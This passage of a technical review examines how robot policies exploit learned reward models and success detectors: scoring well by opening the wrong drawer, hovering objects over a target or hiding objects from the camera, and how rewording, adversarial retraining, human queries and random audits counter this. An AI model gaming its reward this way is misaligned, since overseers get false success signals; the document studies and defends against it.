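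The classifier stays fixed during policy training, and the policy receives a reward of 1 only when the predicted probability of success exceeds .85. The final policies succeeded in 98–100% of trials on the four tasks. But the operator took over during training whenever the robot went wrong, which could have kept the policy away from states that fooled the classifier. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the hard negatives with reducing false positives, but they didn't train a policy with a classifier trained without them.

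The drawer task provides more direct evidence. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier on outcomes recorded by the simulator, which count opening the wrong drawer as a failure. The classifier gave below-average scores to the warm-start policy's wrong-object failures. Policies trained with this classifier succeeded more often without opening the wrong drawer more often, whereas training with Robometer had increased both rates. A classifier can therefore learn to distinguish this failure from success in images if its training data contain examples of it.

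An engineer can also fine-tune a general reward model on failures from the target setting. Liang and colleagues did this with about 11,000 recordings of successes and failures from RoboFAC, a dataset of robot errors and corrections. Fine-tuning raised Robometer's gap from .14 to .30. The same procedure gave an ordinary Qwen3-VL model a gap of only .008, so the added failures weren't enough without the earlier reward training.

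### Searching for a better question

Gumbsch and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and reword the question. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses 3 to 10 successful demonstrations and no failed attempts. It cuts each demonstration into clips of increasing length and treats those that end before the task is done as failures.

A second VLM receives the current wording, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the reward model misjudged, and it proposes a new wording. The search adopts the proposal if it increases

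TNR + 0.01 · TPR

The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model rejects, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it recognises as finished. The search repeats this step 100 times.

Because successes carry so little weight, the search can get stuck on a wording that makes the model answer "no" to everything. On the task of placing a can in a container, the original wording scores .739 + .01 × 1 = .749, "always no" scores 1 + 0 = 1, and a perfect wording scores only 1.01. A new wording can replace "always no" only if it recognises some successes and accepts fewer than 1% of the unfinished clips. To guard against this, Gumbsch and colleagues run ten searches per task, five with each of two VLMs writing the wordings, and keep the best result.

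| Task | Unfinished clips accepted: before → after | Finished clips recognised: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Place a can in a container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so they don't show that the new wording rejects every failure a policy might produce. The model also now misses 14 of every 15 successes on the square nut.

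Even so, the new wordings led to better policies. In MetaWorld they raised success by up to 40%, and when the task was to push a mug under a coffee machine, the policy came close to one trained on the ground truth. On the nut task, where the original question had produced rising reward and no success, the reward model still recognised only a small share of finished clips, but its reward no longer favoured unfinished stages. A physical arm putting a lid on a pot did about as well with the new wordings as with a hand-written success test. After about 100 rollouts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original question.

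In the same MetaWorld comparison, policies trained with RoboReward solved none of the four tasks. RoboReward had learned mostly from real camera images, which may explain why its training on failures did not help in a simulator. A few demonstrations from the test scene helped more there than tens of thousands of examples from elsewhere.

Demo2Reward's main weakness is that all its failure examples are early parts of successful attempts. They can expose a model that judges a task complete too early, but they never include a missed grasp or the wrong object. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the wording may overfit to the few demonstrations if the visual conditions change. Some wordings already look fragile. One calls a blue stick red. Another, for closing a box, asks whether the box is off the table with a green dot visible on top but never mentions the lid. Taken literally, it would reward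 lifting an open box, but policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with the alternatives, so there is no sign that they exploited it.

### The same video, a different verdict

Rewording can repair a reward model because its scores depend heavily on wording, but that dependence is also a weakness. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 videos of real robots and 21,673 rewritten instructions. They discarded a rewrite if any of the three language models checking it found a change in meaning. In one example, a robot had to put a radish in a pink bowl. Changing the start of the instruction from "Pick radish, then" to "After picking radish" produced opposite grades, 1 and 5, for the same video.

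The table shows how often a video received a failing grade (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing grade (4 or 5) under another.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action restated as a goal, or the reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
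| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

The general-purpose models here are no longer current, but larger models in the same family weren't reliably more stable. RoboReward did much better, which suggests that training on graded robot videos helps. The test favors RoboReward, though, because the test videos come from Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

Engineers normally keep the wording of the instruction fixed throughout policy training, so the policy doesn't receive contradictory rewards for the same behaviour. But the wording determines which failures earn reward, so a reward model that passes a check with one wording may accept different failures with another.

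Jeung and colleagues tried two remedies. Averaging the scores over several rewrites reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them, and it multiplies the number of model queries. The other remedy adds a penalty during training:

error = prediction error + λ · (variance of the score across rewrites)

With this penalty, contradictions in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model fell from 20.0% to 5.7% on the hardest type of rewrite. Its average grading error also fell, from about 1.0 to 0.4. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on graded videos rather than from the penalty itself, especially as RoboReward-4B reaches 8.6% without the penalty.

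A good reward model keeps its score when the instruction's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and lowers the score when the instruction names an object that the robot didn't handle. Stability under rewording alone doesn't show that the scores depend on the instruction's meaning, because a model that ignored the instruction would give every wording the same score.

### Why the wrong drawer still scores well

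Robometer was trained on many videos paired with the wrong instruction, yet policies trained on it still opened the wrong drawer more often, probably because most of those examples were too easy. Liang and colleagues sample pairs of videos with different instructions from across a dataset with 21 kinds of robot. A typical pair might combine the instruction "open the drawer" with one video of a drawer and one of a robot folding a towel. The model can choose correctly by recognising a drawer, without identifying which drawer the instruction means.

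Suppose only 1% of the mismatched pairs show the same action in the same scene and differ only in the object. A model that gets all the other pairs right and performs at chance on these is right 99.5% of the time. Its average comparison error is 0.01 × ln 2 ≈ 0.007, which leaves little for further training to reduce. The real share of such pairs is unknown, but Robometer's behaviour fits this explanation. Its score for drawer videos dropped almost to zero when the instruction was about a cup, but barely changed when it named another drawer.

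RoboReward's changed instructions are harder because they apply to the same video and often mention objects in it, but RoboReward still gave opening the wrong drawer the same average score as opening the right one. This may be because VLMs describe the videos and check the labels. A VLM that can't tell which drawer opened may mislabel the example or discard it as ambiguous, which leaves the reward model without correct examples of the cases it most needs to learn.

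Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives that show the same action on another object in the scene. This might not require new recordings. If a video shows a robot opening the middle of three drawers, pairing it with "open the top drawer" and "open the bottom drawer" gives two hard negatives. The labels would have to come from someone who knows which drawer moved, or from a simulator. No one has yet retrained Robometer or RoboReward this way and tested whether policies still exploit them.

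Even then, the new examples would cover only the confusions that someone thought to include. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may misjudge rare or task-specific failures outside its training data, and that it can't detect contact forces or how secure a grasp is. A model that stays fixed during policy training keeps these errors. Suppose again that a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 rollouts and the detector accepts 5 of the 95 failures. If better training data cut those 5 false positives to 1, the share of rewarded rollouts that are failures would fall from half to a sixth. But if the remaining false positive is easier to repeat than a success, the policy can still learn to produce it.

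## Does retraining the reward model against the policy help?

A reward model that keeps learning while the policy trains can correct errors that nobody anticipated. In *adversarial reward training*, the policy's rollouts supply new examples of failure. If the policy learns to hold a can over the bin, images of that pose enter the training data as failures, and the pose's score falls.

Fu and colleagues built their 2018 method, VICE, on this idea. The user supplies only examples of success, and the software then repeats three steps:

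1. The policy acts, and the software stores the states it reaches.
2. A classifier, called the *discriminator*, learns to separate the user's examples from the policy's states, all of which count as failures.
3. The policy trains on a reward from the updated discriminator.

### How an exploited pose loses its reward

The discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) )

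D is the estimated probability that state s and movement a belong to the success examples. π(a|s) is the policy's own probability of choosing that movement. f is the output of a neural network, and it also serves as the reward. Rearranging gives

log( D / (1 − D) ) = f − log π

VICE's learning algorithm adds −log π to each reward to encourage varied behaviour, so the policy maximises exactly the right-hand side. Its reward is higher when it reaches states that the discriminator can't tell from the user's examples.

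For a state that comes from the policy, the discriminator's training error is −log(1 − D), and the slope of this error with respect to f is D. Each update therefore lowers the reward fastest where a failure looks most like a success. Suppose D starts at .90 for an arm that holds the can over the bin, π stays at 0.1, and each round of updates lowers f for that pose by 2D:

| Rounds of updates | D for the held can | Reward f |
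| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | .90 | −0.1 |
| 1 | .60 | −1.9 |
| 2 | .31 | −3.1 |
| 3 | .20 | −3.7 |

The state with the can in the bin also started at .90, but it keeps its reward of about −0.1 as long as the policy rarely reaches it. After one round of retraining, finishing the task gives 1.8 more reward per step than hovering. A common exploit also loses its reward sooner than a rare one because it supplies more of the negative examples.

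Singh and colleagues draw the negatives from a *replay buffer*, which also stores states from earlier in training, so hovering still counts as a failure after the policy stops doing it. If the negatives came only from the newest rollouts, the discriminator could stop treating hovering as a failure, and the policy could return to it.

Retraining the reward model does not help if a real grasp and a hand in front of the object look the same to the camera, because every update that lowers the reward for one also lowers it for the other.

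### The early comparisons with fixed classifiers

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier that stayed fixed during policy training. The three simulated tasks were navigating a maze, walking to a target with a four-legged "ant", and pushing an object with a robot arm. Over five runs per setting, the policies trained with VICE finished closer to the goal. This result is the usual evidence that policies exploit fixed classifiers. But they measured the final distance to the goal, which doesn't show how many failures the fixed classifier accepted.

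Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with camera images, starting from ten success examples per task. VICE succeeded in all five runs of pushing a mug onto a coaster, while the fixed classifier succeeded in only some. VICE failed in some runs of opening a cabinet door, but the fixed classifier failed in nearly all. On a physical arm, VICE alone also did better than a fixed classifier, though it failed every run of one of the three tasks.

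Exploitation may not explain all of these failures. In the simulated tasks, a true yes-or-no reward, which no policy can exploit, failed about as often as the fixed classifier. Singh and colleagues point out that a neural classifier can switch abruptly from "failure" to "success", which gives the policy as little guidance as a yes-or-no reward. They smoothed their classifiers by training them on blends of two images, with the labels blended to match. Part of VICE's advantage could therefore come from better guidance towards the goal.

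### What happens when the policy succeeds

VICE labels every state from the policy as a failure, including real successes. This does little harm at first, when there are hardly any. Suppose all of the user's examples show the can in the bin, and the policy spends a share q of its time in that state. The best possible discriminator then gives the finished state

D = 1 / (1 + q)

so its log-odds, the quantity the policy maximises, are log(1/q). They fall from 4.6 at q = 1% to 0.7 at q = 50%, and reach 0 for a perfect policy. The reward for success fades as the policy improves. By the end, D is one half for a finished task, so the discriminator is no longer usable as a success detector.

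Although a perfect discriminator would still score failures lower than successes, a real one can reduce its training error more easily by memorising the user's examples and rejecting everything else. More examples make memorising harder. Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000 per task, and Singh and colleagues put the usual requirement for images at around 50,000.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed to stop calling the policy's states failures. They treat them as an unlabelled mixture, in which a share η are successes and the rest are failures. Let L₊ be the average error from calling a set of states successes, and L₋ the average error from calling them failures. The discriminator minimises

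η · L₊(examples) + max( 0, L₋(rollouts) − η · L₋(examples) )

The subtraction removes the part of the error that comes from real successes among the rollouts. Suppose half of the policy's states are successes with D = .9, and the other half are failures with D = .1. Calling all of them failures gives an average error of 1.20, nearly all of it from the successes, so training would push the scores of real successes down. The user's examples show that a success contributes 2.30, and 1.20 − 0.5 × 2.30 leaves 0.05, which is the error from the failures alone. The max stops a flexible network from driving the difference far below zero, which no real error could reach. (The actual algorithm allows a small tolerance.)

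Tests of the corrected method used a simulated Jaco arm and demonstrations instead of success images. The baseline was *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains a discriminator against the policy much as VICE does. On lifting a banana-shaped object, the corrected method learned faster than GAIL and came close to the expert. On stacking two cubes, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but didn't reach the best possible performance.

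The discriminators' scores explain the difference. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, but accepted fewer and fewer of those that Xu and Denil had held out. The corrected discriminator kept accepting all of them. Neither accepted more than a few of a fixed set of failures. This last result is one of the few measurements of false positives over the course of training, although it uses old failures rather than the ones the policy was learning at the time.

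The method's weak point is that it keeps η, the assumed share of successes, constant while the true share rises during training. On the lifting task, an η of 0.5 worked best. When η was too high, the discriminator also classified failures as successes. If a policy has never succeeded, its true share is zero, so with an η of 0.5 the discriminator is trained as though some of the policy's states were successes. The method doesn't specify which states these should be, and a can held over the bin is more likely to be treated as a success than a can on the table. This problem didn't appear in the lifting runs, but the failures in their tests may not have looked much like successes.

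### A fixed reward model with a retrained filter

Xu and Denil also used their discriminator to protect a fixed reward model. They first trained an image-based reward model on rollouts scored with the true reward. The rollouts came from every stage of an earlier policy's training, so they included many failures. Policies still exploited the model. In the lifting task, one policy dropped the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view, and the reward stayed high. In the stacking task, another policy hid all the objects from the camera.

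These cases resemble the 2017 robot's trick more than most modern cases do, and the reward model in them certainly worked from images. Xu and Denil illustrate them with single rollouts and don't count how often they occur.

The retrained discriminator acts as a filter. It estimates whether a state resembles those on which the reward model learned, and the policy receives

r̂(s) = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

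In the published examples, the filter cut the reward once the gripper left the view or the objects disappeared. Policies trained with it did about as well on lifting as those trained on the true reward. Using the lowest score from several reward models, a common precaution, did not help on that task. Treating all of the policy's states as negatives did not help either, because it made the rewards too low instead of too high.

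The filter is suited to catching blocked views because they look unlike ordinary training images. It would probably help less when the robot uses the wrong drawer or leaves a task half-finished, because those states can look familiar and still get the wrong score.

### Memorising the background

Even with correct labels, a discriminator can separate two sets of images by details that have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated Sawyer arm to lift a red cube, with 100 human demonstrations as the positive examples. When they added a blue and a green block to the scene, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks started in each demonstration. The policy had no control over those positions, so nothing it did could earn the reward.

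One experiment tested whether the discriminator was using the blocks' starting positions to tell the policy's rollouts from the demonstrations. The policy's training rollouts started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions, and the policy did much better.

Their remedy, TRAIL, gives the discriminator images that it should be unable to tell apart, namely the first ten frames of the demonstrations and of the policy's rollouts, before either has done much of the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them. This penalises the discriminator for using details such as block positions, lighting or gripper colour, without needing a list of them.

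The table gives the approximate best reward, out of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Augmentation means randomly changing the images, such as by cropping them or altering their brightness.

| Discriminator | Cube only | Cube only, no augmentation | Extra blocks | Extra blocks, no augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without early-frame constraint | 165 | 115 | 30 | 5 |
| With early-frame constraint (TRAIL) | 155 | 165 | 180 | 10 |

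With the extra blocks, the policy needed both the constraint and the augmentation. In the simple scene, either one was enough, and the reward dropped to 115 only when both were missing. Testing with augmentation in the simple scene would therefore not have shown that the policy needs the constraint when there are extra blocks.

In both rows, rollouts also stop early to reduce mislabelled successes. A rollout ends once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median for that rollout for ten steps in a row, so successful states rarely end up among the negatives. But a high score can also mean that the policy has found an exploit, and stopping there removes the states that the discriminator should learn to reject. Żołna and colleagues got clearly better results when they used the true reward to decide when to stop, but the true reward is unavailable on most real robots.

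TRAIL would need to be adapted to work with VICE, because it uses the early frames of demonstrations and VICE uses only photographs of the finished task. The user would also have to photograph the untouched scene under the same conditions.

### Retraining today's reward models

Few papers seem to retrain a large visual reward model on the policy's latest rollouts. *VLAW* updates its policy and world model repeatedly, but it fine-tunes the VLM that judges success just once, in the first round. *Large Reward Models* (2026) keeps its reward models frozen while the policy trains. Luo and colleagues also tested only frozen models, so their drawer experiments don't show whether retraining would have stopped the policy from opening the wrong drawer.

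Some progress models keep learning during policy training. *PROGRESSOR* (2024) learns from expert videos, then adjusts its estimates with an adversarial "push-back" on the policy's own, less expert observations. In simulation, it reports better policies than earlier methods. Its physical-robot experiments instead tested whether a model pretrained on videos of people helps a robot learn from noisy demonstrations. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses a similar push-back against false positives in states that look familiar.

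*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent match to VICE. The method retrains a 4-billion-parameter VLM after each round of rollouts, using each rollout's observed outcome. The model estimates p, the probability that the current rollout will end in success, and the policy receives a reward of p − 1 at every step. The training target for the last frame is the outcome, 1 or 0. For earlier frames, the target is the estimate from a slowly updated copy of the model one step later, so the outcome gradually spreads back through the rollout. Successful rollouts are labelled as successes, which avoids VICE's main labelling problem.

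Retraining can help because the correct value of p depends on what the policy does next. Suppose the policy releases the can in 90% of the rollouts in which it reaches the bin. A can held over the bin then has p = 0.9, and each step there incurs a penalty of 0.1. If the policy starts to hover and releases the can only 20% of the time, the correct value drops to 0.2 and the penalty should rise to 0.8. A model retrained on the new outcomes can learn this, while a fixed model keeps applying the 0.1 penalty.

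On physical robots, the method raised success by 20–26% over the starting policy and did 8–12% better than a fixed version of the same reward model. In conditions unlike the training data, it beat the fixed version by 15–20%. The fixed version had learned from the same accumulated rollouts, so the comparison tests the effect of when the reward model learns from them. It doesn't show how much worse a model would do if it never saw the newer failures. It also relies on success rates, which the drawer experiments showed can rise while one kind of failure spreads.

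In simulation, the model separated successes from failures very well, with a rank correlation of .98 on LIBERO, compared with .85 for a fine-tuned Robometer. But the test rollouts came from the same policy as its training rollouts, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would score rollouts from a policy that has since learned to exploit it.

The way Wu and colleagues label failed rollouts could also weaken the defence. They give a failed rollout a higher target the more it resembles successful ones, rather than always labelling it 0, because some rollouts run out of time just short of the goal. This soft label rewards a rollout that ends with the can over the bin, whether it ran out of time or the policy has learned to stop there.

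### Why retraining is rare

The time needed to recompute rewards is one likely reason. In Singh and colleagues' version of VICE, the software recalculates the rewards of stored states whenever it updates the policy. This takes little compute because the reward model is a small network with two convolutional layers. Their book-shelving task took 19,000 steps and about three hours on the robot. Schroeder and colleagues measured SOLE-R1's speed at one second per frame. At that speed, scoring the task's frames once would take more than five hours, and each update of the reward model would make the scores outdated. Even with a frozen model, *Large Reward Models* queries the VLM only at intervals and reuses the last score in between.

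Updating the model itself is less of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues trained theirs by adjusting only a small set of weights added to the VLM.

The new rollouts also need correct labels. VICE avoids this by labeling them all failures, but Wu and colleagues' method requires the true outcome of every rollout. An engineer who has those outcomes could reward the policy with them directly. The reward model is then useful mainly for guiding the policy before a rollout ends, which is a smaller role than judging success without supervision. That guidance can still matter. On LIBERO's long tasks, rewarding only the outcome lowered success by 1.4%, while a version of Wu and colleagues' model that was held fixed raised it by 10.8% with the same number of rollouts.

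*Cooper* (2025) reports that updating the reward model during training countered reward hacking in language models that solve problems with checkable answers. The method combines the learned reward with rule-based checks and uses other language models to update the reward model. Robots outside a simulator are usually at a disadvantage because they have no equivalent to the rule-based checks.

Developers may also hesitate to give up a general reward model. Robometer and RoboReward are meant to score many robots and tasks without further training. Repeated updates on one robot's attempts at one task could make them worse at scoring other robots and tasks, and each laboratory would end up with its own version. When *VLAW* updates its world model, it mixes in the original training data to prevent overfitting to the few new rollouts. The same could work for a reward model, though updates would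 take longer.

Finally, retraining makes exploitation harder to measure. The usual warning sign is that the learned reward rises while the true reward doesn't, but this assumes that the learned reward means the same thing throughout training. Under VICE, the learned reward can fall because the policy is succeeding. In a simulator, researchers could get around this by saving a copy of the reward model after each round and having every copy score the failed rollouts from all the rounds. If the newer copies reject the old exploits but accept just as many of the latest failures, retraining has only moved the policy from one exploit to the next.

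## How much human checking is needed?

Adversarial training labels everything the policy does as a failure, including its successes. A person could supply correct labels, but not for tens of thousands of states. Singh and colleagues therefore had an algorithm select a few states for a person to label. Each of these label requests is called an *active query*.

### Asking about the highest score

The queries run alongside policy training:

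1. The policy acts for a fixed number of steps.
2. The software picks the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query.
3. A person looks at the image and answers whether it shows a success.
4. The classifier trains on the answer, and the policy continues with the updated reward.

A more common rule is to ask about the state where the prediction is least certain. OpenAI chose pairs of clips in this way in 2017. For a yes-or-no classifier, uncertainty is the entropy

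H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. Suppose the classifier gives p = 0.95 to an arm that holds a can over the bin, and p = 0.5 to a blurred image of the arm on its way there. The entropies are 0.29 and 1, so the uncertainty rule asks about the blurred image. But the reward is log p, which is −0.05 for the held can and −0.69 for the blurred image, so the policy learns to hold the can. The classifier is confidently wrong about that pose, and the uncertainty rule may never ask about it.

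Asking a person about the highest-scoring state checks the kind of state that the policy is learning to reach. If the person says the state is not a success, they have found a false positive, the only kind of error that a policy seeking high scores can exploit. Singh and colleagues report that choosing states by the reward model's uncertainty instead didn't work very well in practice, though they publish no figures comparing the two rules.

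### Three tasks on a real arm

The queries were tested on a Sawyer arm that received only camera images. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of the completed task, then answered one query every 250 steps, or every 500 for the cloth task. The table shows success over ten trials per task.

| Task | Training | Queries | Fixed classifier | Queries only | Adversarial training only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
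| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 steps, 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 steps, 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 19,000 steps, 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than one state in 200. At five seconds per answer, even 75 queries take only about six minutes.

The combined method was the only one that solved all three tasks, but the evidence is weak. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and the difference between 10 and 6 successes could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). The paper also reports no repeated training runs on the robot. In simulation, with five runs per method, the order for pushing was reversed, as adversarial training alone succeeded every time and queries alone succeeded only sometimes.

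The combined method also uses the answers differently. Adversarial training already counts every state from the policy as a failure, so only a "yes" has an effect, by adding the image to the user's examples of success. If the person had answered "no" to all 25 queries about the mug, the combined method would have been the same as adversarial training alone. Any real advantage over adversarial training must therefore come from the extra successes. Singh and colleagues don't report how many answers were "yes" and didn't test whether 25 more success images at the start would have worked as well.

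### What later work adds

None of the later works discussed here repeats this four-way comparison. The closest is *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which updates a success classifier while an operator watches the robot. When the operator confirms that the robot has completed the task, that frame becomes an example of success. Every other frame counts as a provisional failure, even if the classifier scored it as a success, so the classifier never trains on its own false positives as successes.

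The researchers changed the scene twice during each of two training runs, one for pushing candy and one for stowing a medicine box. Measured against the operator's confirmations, the updated classifier ended with a balanced accuracy of about 96% on the candy task and 91% on the medicine box task. A fixed classifier ended at 46% and 40%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The figures probably flatter the updated classifier, because its test frames came from the same pool as its training frames. They also measure agreement with the operator, not true success. The chance that the operator confirms a frame o is

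P(confirmed | o) = q(o) · P(success | o)

where q(o) is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If the operator confirms 90% of successes in clear view but only 45% of those behind the arm, the classifier learns to give the second group half the score.

Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of candy trials and 73% of medicine-box trials, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. These results show that a fixed classifier can become outdated when the scene changes, but the trials didn't test whether the updates stop a policy from exploiting the classifier.

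Unlike Singh and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues don't recalculate stored rewards after a correction, so earlier false rewards stay in EvoHIL's training data.

### What random checks can establish

Neither method estimates how many of the claimed successes are false. For that, a person has to review a random sample. If a share f of the claimed successes is false, the chance that n random checks include at least one false success is

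1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False share of claimed successes | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If an engineer checks a sample of 59 claimed successes and all of them are real, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all claimed successes are false. Estimating the false share takes more checking: if it is about 5%, a person would have to review roughly 460 claimed successes to estimate it to within two percentage points. The total number of rollouts hardly affects these sample sizes, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

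Human checkers should sample from the claimed successes, not from all rollouts. The detector in the earlier example accepts 5 real successes and 5 failures out of every 100 rollouts. False positives are 5% of all rollouts, so it takes about 59 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. But half of the accepted rollouts are false positives, so five random checks among those have a 97% chance of finding one.

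Reviewing the highest-scoring rollouts can reveal an exploit, but it can't measure how common false successes are. Suppose a detector accepts 1,000 rollouts, and the ten with the highest scores all show a new exploit. Reviewing those ten would expose it, whereas ten random checks would have only about a 10% chance of including it if it appears nowhere else. The engineer still wouldn't know how many of the other 990 are false successes, so the false share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. In the warm-start drawer study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts were wrong-object failures, so a person could have found the problem in a few minutes.

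Reviewing only the highest-scoring attempts can also miss an exploit. If real successes score 0.90 and hovering scores 0.85, the top of the list may contain only successes, even though the policy gets almost as much reward by hovering. Random checks would find the hovering once it is common enough, so an engineer with time for 60 reviews could split them between top-scoring and random attempts.

### Why one round of checks isn't enough

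A random check gives evidence only about the policy that produced the sample, so the timing of checks matters. Suppose an exploit makes up 1% of claimed successes in the first round of training and doubles its share each round, reaching 16% in the fifth. A person who does 50 checks in the first round has about a 40% chance of seeing the exploit. Spreading those checks evenly, with ten in each of the five rounds, raises the chance to 96%. Doing all 50 in the fifth round would almost certainly reveal the exploit, but by then the policy would have been learning from it for four rounds.

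The check of the starting policy's rollouts described earlier has the same limit. Singh and colleagues' queries do keep up with the policy as it changes, because each draws only on states visited since the previous query. An engineer should also take a new sample after updating the reward model, because the update can create new false positives.

### What people do in current robot training

Many projects still rely heavily on people, but few use them mainly to check a reward model. In HIL-SERL, an operator takes over the robot when it goes wrong (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). The company Physical Intelligence uses human verdicts directly in its training method, RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*). In VLAC, a learned model supplies the reward and people help the robot explore (Zhai,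 Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*).

| Method | Source of the success verdict | Human work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | One classifier per task | About 200 success and 1,000 failure images, 20–30 demonstrations, corrections during training | 100% success on nearly all tasks, mostly after 1–2.5 hours |
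| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | People | Verdicts on 300 rollouts per round | Over 90% success after one round |
| RECAP, cardboard boxes | People | Verdicts on 960 rollouts per round, 360 of them with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling the box after two rounds |
| VLAC | Learned model | Demonstrations and guided exploration | From about 30% to 90% in 200 rollouts, up to 100% with human help |

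Collecting images for a HIL-SERL classifier usually takes about five minutes, plus any extra collection needed to correct false positives and false negatives. The finished classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate, but this is a weaker guarantee than it sounds if most of the test images are failures. With five failures for every success, a classifier that always answers "failure" is 83% accurate. A classifier with 95% accuracy would make 60 errors on 1,200 such images, and if all 60 were false positives, 23% of the images it accepted would be failures.

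HIL-SERL's operator may make up for some of these errors. When the operator moves the arm away from a misleading pose, the policy stops collecting reward there, even if the operator labels nothing. The operator corrects the policy often at first and less often as it improves. None of the experiments discussed here measures how much exploitation these corrections prevent.

Intervening during training also takes people much more work than answering 75 queries. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL for needing human intervention throughout training. In five tasks that *UniIntervene* (2026) tested, HIL-SERL had an average human intervention rate of 34.3%. Automating some of the interventions lowered the human rate to 14.6% and raised success from 81% to 88%. *GAINS* (2026) notes that real human interventions also often come late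 or contain errors.

A poor reward model can increase this workload. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) replaced the judgments an operator enters by keyboard in HIL-SERL with automatic ones on three real tasks. With the paper's own VLM-based reward, the operator gradually intervened less and success rose. With RoboReward, which had trouble telling near-successes from successes, the operator still intervened often and success didn't improve reliably.

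In RECAP, a person labels each rollout a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward. The robot gets −1 per step, then 0 at the end of a success or a large penalty at the end of a failure. A second network learns to predict the remaining reward, and training uses these predictions to decide which movements to favour. Because a person judges the outcome, the policy can't earn the final reward by exploiting a success detector, but the second network's predictions can still be wrong about individual movements.

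Labeling is a small part of the total effort. One round of 960 box rollouts would take 160 robot-hours if each lasted the full ten minutes allowed. Amin and colleagues still list the reliance on human labels, corrections and resets as a limitation.

More detailed labels take more effort. *ARM* (2026) reports that giving every video frame a progress value between 0 and 1 is tiring and that annotators often disagree. Its annotators instead mark only whether the robot has advanced, gone backwards or made no real progress. A model trained on these answers then labels the remaining videos, so the model's labels also need checking.

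### Auditing an automatic judge

Automatic success detectors also replace people in tests of finished policies, where the detectors' judgments can be compared with people's. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built robot stations that run a policy, judge the result and reset the scene without supervision. For each scene, they fine-tuned a VLM as the detector, using about 1,000 labelled images that took less than ten minutes to collect. They used a detector only if its accuracy exceeded 95%. Otherwise, they collected images it had misjudged and retrained it.

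They evaluated six policies on five tasks, with 50 automatic trials and 50 human-run trials for each combination. The automatic and human success rates had an average correlation of .942, but some individual counts were far apart:

| Policy and task | Successes, automatic | Successes, human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open π₀, put an eggplant in the sink | 47 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Open π₀, fold a cloth | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
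| SuSIE, close a drawer | 18 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| Octo, close a drawer | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All 30 combinations | 408 of 1,500 | 379 of 1,500 |

The two counts were equal in 18 combinations, and the automatic count was higher in ten of the other 12. Some of the differences may be due to chance because the trials were separate, but the pattern suggests that false positives are more common than false negatives.

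An error of this size matters little when ranking policies, but it could ruin training. Over the five tasks, the detector counted 11 successes for the two weakest policies, Octo and SuSIE-LL, while human evaluators counted 2. If reinforcement learning started from either policy with this detector as its reward, most of the early rewards could be false.

Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 automatic trials of the eggplant task. In three, the system had failed to reset the scene, and the detector counted a success by mistake. A detector that uses only the final image can't distinguish an eggplant the robot moved from one that was already in place. The error rate was 6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 17%, so 50 trials are too few to show whether such errors are rare or common.

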